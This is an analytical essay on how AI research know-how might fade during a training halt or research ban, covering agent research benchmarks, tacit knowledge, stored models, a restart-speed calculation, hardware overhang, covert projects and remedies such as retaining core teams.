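No study has compared how quickly different kinds of AI know-how would disappear. The evidence suggests roughly this order, with the most exposed first:

1. Judging which small experiments will hold at full scale. People learn this by comparing small tests with large runs, and either kind of pause would stop the large runs. Epoch AI's examples show why small tests can mislead. The evidence that only a few people have this judgment is indirect and comes mainly from what companies pay them.
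2. Running the largest training jobs as a team. Raff's failure with every cluster-scale paper and the long list of faults in Meta's OPT logbook both suggest that outsiders would struggle. Meta's later success with automation puts this skill second, because good tools could replace many experienced engineers if somebody kept the tools working.
3. Choosing and preparing training data. Companies publish little about it, so an outsider would have to start almost from nothing. Much of it is probably in company files, which makes deletion a greater danger than forgetting.
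4. The reasons for particular settings, and the record of what failed. Raff's results with and without replies from authors are the best evidence that such details go unrecorded. New staff could rediscover many of them cheaply on small models, and a company that expected a halt could ask its engineers to write down the rest before they left.
5. Training and debugging small models. Handbooks, courses and public code cover this well, and a very large number of people can do it. A training halt would leave them free to practise, but a long research ban would reduce their number.
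6. The basic methods, such as backpropagation and the design of the transformer. Thousands of papers and textbooks describe them, and Karpathy's success with a text from 1989 suggests that they would survive a halt of several decades.

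## Whether AI systems would preserve the know-how

When Georgetown's machine translation team broke up in the 1960s, its know-how survived only in people's memories, some papers, and a program that nobody improved. An AI laboratory that closed today would also leave behind models that can write code and plan experiments.

In late 2026, AI models write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) Several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours, where researchers could get help with technical problems, because agents now did much of that work.

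Some know-how is stored in models' weights and in the instructions, notes and transcripts that accumulate as people direct agents in writing. A lab can keep these files after its researchers retire or resign. But a model's weights can't contain a full account of how its developers made it, because they had to collect the training data before training ended. A new team would have to give the model the old logs to read.

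### How well agents do research

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) was an early test of whether agents could rebuild research from its written record. The agents received 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and had to write code that reproduced the results, without seeing the authors' code. OpenAI and the papers' authors divided the work into 8,316 small items so agents could earn partial credit. The best agent scored 21 percent. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41 percent after 48 hours of work.

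Models have improved greatly since then, but missing code was still a serious obstacle for the best agents in the 2026 RECLAIM test.

Replication tests measure two skills together, programming and deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them. A model reads a research problem and describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the same for every participant, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the model then chooses the next experiment. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models, and making models resist hostile prompts.

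Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, but without AI help in planning experiments. The comparison used the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as these experts, needing roughly 17 hours to match what they achieved in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

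The figure has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, doubles only about every 15 months.

This is good evidence that models could help a restarted project recover one kind of lost know-how. New staff who had the old settings but not the reasons for them could use agents to repeat small experiments and work out many of the reasons. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions, it found none with a component that was new to the literature, and the human experts' submissions had none either. The models' lack of invention matters less for a restart than for new progress, because a team that wants to regain an old capability mostly needs to make known methods work.

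The evaluation nonprofit METR has tested a wider range of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it can complete with about a 50% success rate. Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and the best models can now finish tasks that would take a skilled person several working days.

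Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Opus 5.5 came close, with work that METR rated "borderline above the bar", but a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Faisal notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that METR included few tasks of this kind and that most of the human completion times are estimates.

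Results from real work are more mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to examine how long a task agents could complete with an 80 percent success rate. According to Faisal, the answer was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Agents can therefore do much research work as long as somebody notices when they fail.

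### What the tests leave out

TasteVal runs on a single chip, while a frontier training run uses many thousands, so the models in the test never had to decide whether a result from a small experiment would hold at full scale. That skill is probably the one most at risk in a pause. OpenAI's checks on training runs are closer to the problem the engineer faces when the loss jumps, but noticing the jump is easier than deciding whether to throw away a day of expensive computing and go back to a saved copy of the model.

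The tests also give models clearer feedback than researchers usually get. In TasteVal, a program scores each attempt, typically in under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four of the tasks to see how much the feedback helped. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

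Some of what the models lacked looks much like tacit knowledge. The strongest human participants first measured how much their results varied by chance between runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. The habit is easy to write down, and most statistics courses teach it, but the model did not apply it reliably.

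A laboratory also has to choose which problems are worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test because it supplies the problem. METR (2026) pointed out in January that its earlier tasks were all self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require people to work together. None of these tests requires a model to buy chips, arrange a power supply, negotiate for data, or replace a broken machine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up.

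METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews, fills some of these gaps. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. The models clearly help with frontier work at full scale. But the assessment covered models working with some of the most experienced researchers in the world, and a restart after a long pause would pair them with beginners.

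The assessment also hints at how much know-how is in records. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If written material of that kind would help a competitor, it would also help a new team at Anthropic, and that team could give all of it to a stored model.

### Can a model hold tacit knowledge?

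The philosopher Céline Budding argued in 2025 that language models can hold tacit knowledge as defined by another philosopher, Martin Davies. By his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the same internal state produces its behaviour in every case the rule covers, even if the system can't state the rule. Davies thought neural networks could not meet this condition, but Budding argues that the design of modern language models allows them to. Her claim is about how a model works inside, so it does not show that any particular model has learned what an experienced training engineer knows.

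Collins and Thorne (2026) doubt that models can access the knowledge that matters most in science. They argue that the judgments of expert groups are found in their conversations, which models cannot join. Collins has often cited a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have evidence of gravitational waves. It appeared in a proper journal and looked like any other, but specialists had long since stopped taking Weber's claims seriously. Someone who had read only the literature would not have known to ignore it.

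A Stanford experiment by Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) bears on both positions. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, they collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or a project accepted a piece of code. After searching exhaustively for explicit criteria, they trained some models to predict the judgments from those criteria alone and others from both the criteria and the texts. The models that also used the texts did better in all seven fields. In peer review, fiction and humour, explicit criteria captured only 61 to 85 percent of what was predictable.

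So a model can learn from examples what nobody has managed to put into words, much as an apprentice does. Spangher and colleagues avoid calling this tacit knowledge, though they rule out several other explanations. They also found that the unexplained part tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment, which fits Collins's view that some knowledge belongs to groups. But their models learned part of that group judgment too, from only texts and recorded decisions.

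Evidence from an ordinary workplace supports the same conclusion. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI assistance made novices 34 percent more productive but hardly helped the most experienced. The economists who ran it concluded that the AI had learned the best workers' unwritten methods and passed them on. However, customer service is much more repetitive than frontier research and produces many more examples to learn from.

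If Budding is right and the models have learned the relevant skills, new staff could recover much of the craft after a pause by giving an old model real tasks and watching what it does. The model would be less useful if Collins and Thorne are right, because it would describe every published method fluently but would not identify the ones experts had quietly abandoned. The new team would then repeat old mistakes until it had formed its own community of people who argue about results.

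Whether AI systems would preserve the know-how probably depends mainly on how much of a laboratory's judgment is recorded. Spangher's models could learn from reviewers because conferences keep the reviewers' decisions. A laboratory that stored every proposed experiment, with the decision about it and the result, would give a future model similar material, but an unrecorded decision that two people reached over lunch would be lost. Before a pause, a company could test how much know-how its models and archive preserve by adapting the Nth Country Experiment. It would give both to a few capable newcomers and ask them to complete a medium-sized training run without help from the veterans.

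### Skills that people stop learning

Working with agents makes people write down more of what they know. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 12 percent of the 331 usable answers described new kinds of work, such as setting standards for agents and directing them. To do this, developers turned some of their tacit knowledge into written specifications, which would survive a pause.

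The same habit can stop people from learning. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that some developers may become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. They did not measure this, since they asked what people had gained. Only 9 percent of the 4,000 developers they invited replied, and those who did may have had stronger views about AI than the rest.

If a long halt stopped chip development, more skill could be lost in chip design than in writing training code. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Academia x Industry*, a position paper by engineers and academics, that chip companies depend on knowledge that only their engineers carry, such as why a design may break a particular timing rule. Junior engineers used to pick up some of this knowledge by reviewing code and fixing bugs with senior engineers. If AI agents do that work, junior engineers don't learn it, and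 the agents can't supply what nobody wrote down. Lee and colleagues report that students and designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works. Models also have less training data in this field because companies keep most good chip designs secret.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the few measurements of skill loss so far. In one, after a few months of routine AI assistance, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies they performed without it. In the other, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without. Neither study concerns AI researchers, but the programmers' task resembles the work of a new engineer at an AI laboratory.

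Fewer beginners may get the chance to learn. Brookings cites payroll records of millions of American workers, which show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 16 percent in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers' employment held steady. Supporters of the technology point out that AI could also be an excellent tutor. A university professor writing for Brookings replies that students mostly ask it for answers. That is one teacher's impression, and a company that depended on training new staff could require them to use AI to learn.

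A halt that also withdrew the models could leave less human skill than a halt in 2020 would have, because engineers in 2020 wrote their own training code and found their own bugs. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's research organisation would lose about three quarters of its labour on the day its agents stopped. An agent-workday is probably worth less, since people often run several agents on work they would otherwise have skipped. But the remaining staff would be out of practice at the tasks they had delegated most.

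### Three ways to store the models

If a halt forbade new training but left existing models in general use, as MIRI's draft treaty would, a team that restarted ten years later would have working models, maintained chips, and staff who used agents every day. Agents could search the old archives and begin small experiments within hours. But the team would lack people who had managed a frontier run, and after ten more years of delegation it might have few who could tell when an agent's advice about such a run was wrong. The American bomb designers of 1958 had a similar problem with their computer programs once the senior staff had left.

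Under a research ban, governments might make companies block their models from explaining banned methods, because a model that explained them to anyone who asked would undo much of a ban on teaching them. The know-how would still be in the weights, and a company could remove the block when the ban ended, but nobody could lawfully learn from it until then.

Suppose companies store the models but nobody may run them during the pause. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. The new team would start with that disk, the old code and the logs, and would first have to get the model running. If the old chips no longer worked, the team would have to adapt the software to new ones. This should be manageable, because the program that runs a model is far simpler than the system that trains one, and the team could check its work against answers saved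 before the pause. Once the model was running, it could help repair the training code.

The staff in this second case would have no recent experience working with agents. But they might be better programmers, because ten years without AI would have forced people to write and debug ordinary software themselves again. That would restore some of the general skill lost through delegation, though not the skill of training large models.

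In the most severe case, governments destroy the models and the research code. A new team would have to work from published papers, textbooks, public software, and whatever former researchers remembered. This would be roughly like rebuilding a network from a paper, as Karpathy did, but at a scale where each wrong guess is expensive. If researchers had delegated much of the detailed work to AI agents for years before the halt, they would remember less of it.

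Destroying every model would be hard, however, because developers have published the weights of many capable models and copies are stored on private computers around the world. A government could realistically destroy only the models that companies had kept private. A team that found a copy of an open model would start from a weaker version of the second case, with an assistant that had learned from the public literature but not from the company's internal records.

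Stored models would preserve the skills for making AI both more capable and safe, and it would be hard to keep one set of skills without the other. A model that can advise on resisting hostile prompts can also advise on choosing training data, and TasteVal tests both abilities. A government that saved the models so that safety research could resume would also save much of the know-how for building stronger ones.

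AI systems might preserve knowledge of how to train models better than knowledge of how to make them safe. Models are strongest at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as lowering a model's loss. Safety research often lacks such a check, and METR's staff found the models' work unusable for designing new tests of AI systems, a central part of that research. On present evidence, a government that can fund only a small core of researchers through a pause would do better to retain people who can judge whether a model is safe than people who can make training more efficient.

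## How lost knowledge would change the speed of a restart

Few people have tried to estimate how much progress would be lost in a pause. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much slower AI capabilities would grow over one year, five years or longer if companies stopped large training runs, and wrote that he had not seen great analysis of the question. In his scenario, people could still fine-tune existing models, build better software around them and run data centres more efficiently. He did not mention that developers might also lose skill. A short calculation can include that loss, though nobody has measured its most important inputs.

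### A simple calculation

Developers can make a more capable model by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. The calculation treats the two as interchangeable, so capability depends on computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It needs four assumptions:

- Before the halt, efficiency was growing threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use.
- The halt destroys know-how worth L years of that progress, so efficiency falls by a factor of 3^L.
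- Afterwards, developers relearn at m times the pace at which the field first made the discoveries, so recovering everything takes L/m years.
- The computing power that a dollar buys grows 35 percent a year. Over a five-year halt it grows by 1.35^5, or about 4.5 times.

If L is 2, developers come back with methods that are one-ninth as efficient and chips that provide 4.5 times as much computing power per dollar. For the same spending, they restart with about half their old effective compute. If m is 3, they need eight months to relearn everything, but they pass their old capability after two and a half months because the better chips make up much of the difference.

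The table shows this case and two others. It also shows what happens if chips do not improve, as MIRI's draft treaty intends. In that case, developers regain their old capability only when they have relearned everything.

| Loss (L) and relearning pace (m) | Restart position, better chips | Time to regain old capability, better chips | Restart position, same chips | Time to regain old capability, same chips |
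|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.25, m = 3 | 3.4 times ahead | None | About three quarters | 1 month |
| L = 2, m = 3 | About half | 2.5 months | One ninth | 8 months |
| L = 4, m = 2 | About a twentieth | 16 months | One eighty-first | 2 years |

With these inputs, five years of chip improvements make up for about 1.4 years of lost know-how, so developers who lose less than that restart ahead of where they stopped.

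The table leaves out the time needed to hire people and turn them into teams. If that takes a year, and serious relearning cannot begin until it is done, the middle case with the same chips takes about 20 months instead of eight. The final training run would add two or three months. Developers could do some of the hiring early if they knew when the pause would end. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a fixed expiry date would let developers use the last part of the pause to prepare.

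The calculation is crude because it assumes that a team with poor methods can always compensate by buying more chips. But a team that cannot keep a large training run going gets little from a larger cluster, and might get less from it than from a small one. Its restart would take longer than the time given in the table.

### What the evidence says about the inputs

L depends first on the kind of pause. It could be negative under a training halt, because researchers would keep finding better methods. If they did so at half the old pace for five years, efficiency would rise by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16. With better chips as well, developers would restart about 70 times ahead of where they stopped, minus any skill they had lost in managing large runs.

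Under a research ban, L would be positive. Benkard's estimate of the forgetting rate at Lockheed, 4 percent a month, offers a rough guide to its size. At that rate, five years without production would make the next aircraft between 2.2 and 4.7 times as expensive, depending on how steep the learning curve is. A loss of efficiency that large in AI would correspond to an L of between 0.7 and 1.4. Assembling an airliner is a poor model for AI research, but the comparison shows that an L of 4 would be extreme by industrial standards.

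Published knowledge also limits the loss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that the methods available to the open-source community may be several months behind the frontier. A company that lost all its secrets could therefore use public methods and lose perhaps half a year, if its new staff could make those methods work. Edward Raff failed to reproduce any paper that needed a cluster of computers, which is a reason to doubt that the new staff could do so quickly at large scale.

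The evidence about m is weaker. Returning developers would know which methods had worked, and stored AI systems could run many of the experiments for them. Much of the work would also need little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A restarted company could rediscover many such innovations at the same time.

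Other innovations would take longer because their benefits change with scale, so developers would have to test them in large experiments. The Soviet bomb project is also a discouraging precedent. It had a detailed description of the American design and still took four years, compared with three for the American project. That would put m below 1, although the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in the same period.

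For a five-year research ban that left the records intact, a reasonable guess is that L would be between 0.5 and 2 and m between 2 and 4. Relearning would then take about six weeks to a year, plus hiring time. A ban that lasted several decades or destroyed the records could come closer to the worst case in the table.

The assumed rate of efficiency growth affects where developers would restart more than how long relearning would take. MIRI's research on how fast followers catch up suggested that efficiency might improve about 20-fold a year. At that rate, losing two years of progress would make methods 400 times less efficient, and even with better chips, developers would restart at about a ninetieth of their old position. Relearning would still take eight months according to the formula.

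### Lost skill delays the overhang

Critics of a pause often worry that chips will improve during it and cause a jump in capabilities when development resumes. The calculation suggests that lost skill would mostly postpone this jump rather than prevent it, because returning developers could not use the chips well at first.

In the middle case with better chips, developers start at half their old position. Over the next eight months their methods become nine times more efficient, whereas eight months of ordinary progress before the halt would have roughly doubled efficiency. They end up at 4.5 times their old position even if chips stop improving on the first day. They pass their old frontier after two and a half months and continue into unfamiliar territory at the same high speed for more than five months. A safety team reassured by the poor results of the first few weeks could be unprepared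 for this.

Governments could limit the jump by lifting the restrictions in stages. Finke imagines the legal limit on training rising gradually, with each increase dependent on some condition. Developers who had relearned everything would still have to wait for the next increase before they could use all their chips.

If chips improve 35 percent a year, ten years of progress would make up for 2.7 years of lost know-how, and twenty years would make up for 5.5. The loss of know-how probably slows at some point, since papers and textbooks survive, while chips could keep improving. A very long halt that did not restrict the chip industry would therefore tend to end in a large overhang.

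Scher and colleagues try to prevent a hardware overhang. Their draft treaty would ban research on better AI chips and let its governing council cap the number of chips made each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and withdraw. There would then be little overhang to offset the delay that any loss of skill would cause in a restart.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, has proposed nearly the opposite, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. One reader pointed out in the published discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that the plan holds back better algorithms while computing power keeps growing. A single easy discovery would then have a much larger effect than it would today, because it could be run on so many more chips. People who remembered the abandoned lines of research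 would be the most likely to make that discovery.

### Whether lost skill is a harm or an aim

Supporters of a research ban consider it practical because few people have the skills to do the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they estimate that only hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve AI algorithms. A companion article, *Why a research ban?*, guesses that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest.

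Scher is less optimistic and expects the total effort to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If 5,000 people do this work today, Yudkowsky and Soares's guess would leave five of them, and Scher's would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500. The difference matters because several hundred people working together may be enough to advance the frontier. They would probably achieve far less if they were scattered across many secret groups.

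These estimates treat people with the right skills as a group to deter and monitor, but none accounts for how those skills would fade over ten years of obeying the law. Forgetting would strengthen their case, since an expert who is badly out of practice is less dangerous to a ban than one who stopped last month. One reader in the *AI 2040* discussion went further and said that the ideal law would forbid anyone to train as an AI researcher or to train others. On this view, the loss of capability skills is part of the ban's purpose.

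One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers can say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. The author was still open to a stricter version if it had political support and there were a way to limit the harm.

Scher acknowledges that a shortage of experts would hold back a secret project only until AI systems can do the research themselves. After that, the project would need only chips. AI already does a growing share of the work at leading companies, so a ban that began in 2030 would gain much less from the dispersal of experts than one that began today.

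Critics argue that a pause would also put safety researchers out of practice, because people learn to make AI safe by trying ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes. In 2023, opponents of a pause argued that it would confine researchers to models like GPT-4, and that safety research had achieved little before researchers had capable general models to study.

This objection is weaker than it was in 2023. Today's models are far more capable, can work for days and sometimes misbehave in serious ways, so researchers would have plenty to study during a halt that kept these models in use. But the objection still counts against a long pause. Researchers who spent fifteen years on the same generation of models would learn a great deal about them and could become overconfident about the next one. They would also have had no practice examining a new, more capable model before its release.

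Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a middle position in a 2026 essay, the tenth in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He supports efforts to slow AI down when safety requires it, but thinks a pause should leave room for safety research on actual AI systems, including research done by AI. He considers a pause of a few years feasible but doubts that governments could enforce one for decades, mainly because secret work on algorithms would be hard to detect. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause if fewer people work on it with less computing power for experiments, which could happen even if researchers forgot nothing.

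Others doubt that the know-how would fade at all. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online conversation from 2026, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs predicts that some developers would break a ban on training within three or four years. The contributor says that research on capabilities needs little computing power, and that the only reason outsiders rarely attempt it is that they expect the leading companies to do it first. If a ban held those companies back, outsiders would have a reason to do the work, and it would spread into grey and black markets.

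Barnett's finding about innovations that required few resources supports part of this argument. A small illegal group could probably preserve some research skills, but it could not practise managing tens of thousands of chips, and its members could not openly recruit, publish or compare results with others. The conversation does not cover how much of a large team's skill would survive under those conditions.

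Lost skill is not a strong argument for or against a pause of about five years. Based on the guesses above, a research ban would lengthen the restart by up to about two years, including the time for hiring. That delay would be useful to supporters of a pause and tolerable to critics. The people and countries that lose the most skill would have more reason to care.

### Who would lose most

Capability teams would lose more than safety teams under a training halt, because safety researchers could keep testing existing models, while specialists in frontier training runs would have none to manage.

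The difference would be smaller under a research ban, because much safety work involves training models or studying how they work, which can also help make them more capable. Scher suggests that researchers whose legitimate work resembles banned research might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication. Safety researchers would often be in this position, and some would probably choose an easier subject.

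Safety teams might also recover more slowly than capability teams. Suppose both lose two years of know-how, but capability teams relearn it at three times the original pace and safety teams at one and a half times. Capability teams would recover in eight months and safety teams in sixteen. For the eight months in between, companies could build frontier models faster than they could check them. These rates are invented, but there are reasons to expect capability teams to recover faster. Many capability experiments can be scored automatically, and companies eager to sell a new model would probably hire the people who build it before the people who check it.

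The leading country has the most unwritten knowledge to lose. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Both countries can read the same papers, so part of the American lead is presumably unpublished know-how. If a worldwide ban made American companies lose seven months more progress than their Chinese competitors, that lead would be gone when the ban ended. The United States would keep any advantage in chips, but it would still have a reason to insist on a retained core, and China would have a reason to object.

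A country that paused alone would do much worse. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. Suppose the United States paused for two years and lost one year's worth of know-how, while China started seven months behind and continued at the normal pace. The United States would restart about 2.4 years behind China in algorithmic progress. It could copy published Chinese research and hire people from other countries, so the gap might close fairly quickly.

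Lost skill also affects how easily a country can leave an agreement. Finke recommends letting a country withdraw with four months' notice if a state outside the agreement starts to catch up. The figure is based on the fastest data centre builds, which took about four months. It suits the agreement Finke has in mind, which limits computing power but leaves research legal, so researchers stay in practice. Under a research ban, a country could give notice, wait four months, and then need most of a year to rebuild its teams. A rival that had never stopped could overtake it in that time.

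Covert projects are the most likely to gain when researchers disperse. Carlsmith calculates that if the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. Both figures assume that methods improve at the usual pace. If a covert project had too few experts and improved its methods at a quarter of that pace, it would need almost nine years to catch up with a tenth of the leader's computing power. How long a pause can safely last therefore depends heavily on whom such a project can hire.

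A ban would put thousands of suitable people on the job market, but hiring them secretly would be risky. Scher lists ways to catch such projects, including interviews with former researchers, financial intelligence about recruitment, and sting operations in which investigators pose as illegal employers. Governments could also pay informers. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An expert who received an unexplained job offer would have good reason to suspect a sting, and an employer would have to worry that any recruit might report the project for money.

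These methods would work less well against a government that hid its own project. It could offer its researchers legal protection, secure buildings and a patriotic reason to stay silent, and it could keep them working together for years. By contrast, Iraq moved its nuclear scientists into related jobs, but its ability to rebuild the programme still decayed. A state that cheated from the first day would lose much less skill than one that complied and later changed its mind.

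### Remedies, and what they would give a violator

A government that wanted to preserve skills during a research ban could keep a core team at work, allow small-scale research, record procedures, or pay people to work on safety. Each of these would make a lawful restart faster, but would also help a government that decided to break the agreement, because it would have the same people and records.

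The effect of keeping a core of researchers is the easiest to estimate. Suppose a country without one needs a year to rebuild its teams and eight months to relearn what they knew. With a core, it might rebuild them in two months and lose only a year's worth of know-how, which would take four months to relearn at the same pace. The restart would take six months instead of twenty, so other countries would have fourteen fewer months to notice a violation and respond.

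The cost would not be a serious obstacle. Keeping a core of 300 people at $2 million a year each, close to the top of the industry's pay scale, would cost $600 million a year. As with the submarine designers RAND studied, a government would have to weigh that expense against the delay and give the core real work to do.

An international core might reduce the danger. If each country's members knew only part of the work, a joint team could restart quickly, but any one country would struggle to restart alone. Such partial knowledge helped to slow Britain's bomb project. But colleagues who talk every day would find it hard to keep their knowledge divided. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion raised a related problem with a proposal to place Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. If the staff discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know about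 it, and either could use it in secret.

Small-scale research would keep more people in practice than a core could. The safest version would let them train small models using only known methods, which would preserve habits such as reading a loss curve without producing better algorithms. It would do little to preserve skill in managing frontier runs. It could also help violators hide, because legal experiments would look much like illegal ones, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of about eight H100s. Allowing new methods would be better for morale and recruitment but would weaken the halt every year.

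Written procedures are the cheapest remedy, and inspections might produce many of them anyway. Scher suggests that companies could be required to keep records of their meetings, code changes and use of computing power, perhaps cryptographically signed to prevent tampering. The same records would help a new team after the pause. Governments could encrypt them so that opening them required keys from several countries, which would help a joint restart far more than a lone violator. However, Scher notes that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small and hard to protect. A government could keep its own copy of the most valuable ones, and the people who wrote them down would still remember some.

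Paying researchers to work on safety has the most advantages. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests funding safer work for the few people who can improve algorithms, as the United States did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Paying 5,000 researchers an average of $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. They would have less reason to join a covert project, and the world would get more safety research whether or not the pause ended. Their government could still move them back to capability work within weeks, so the other countries would need inspectors who knew where they were and what they were working on.
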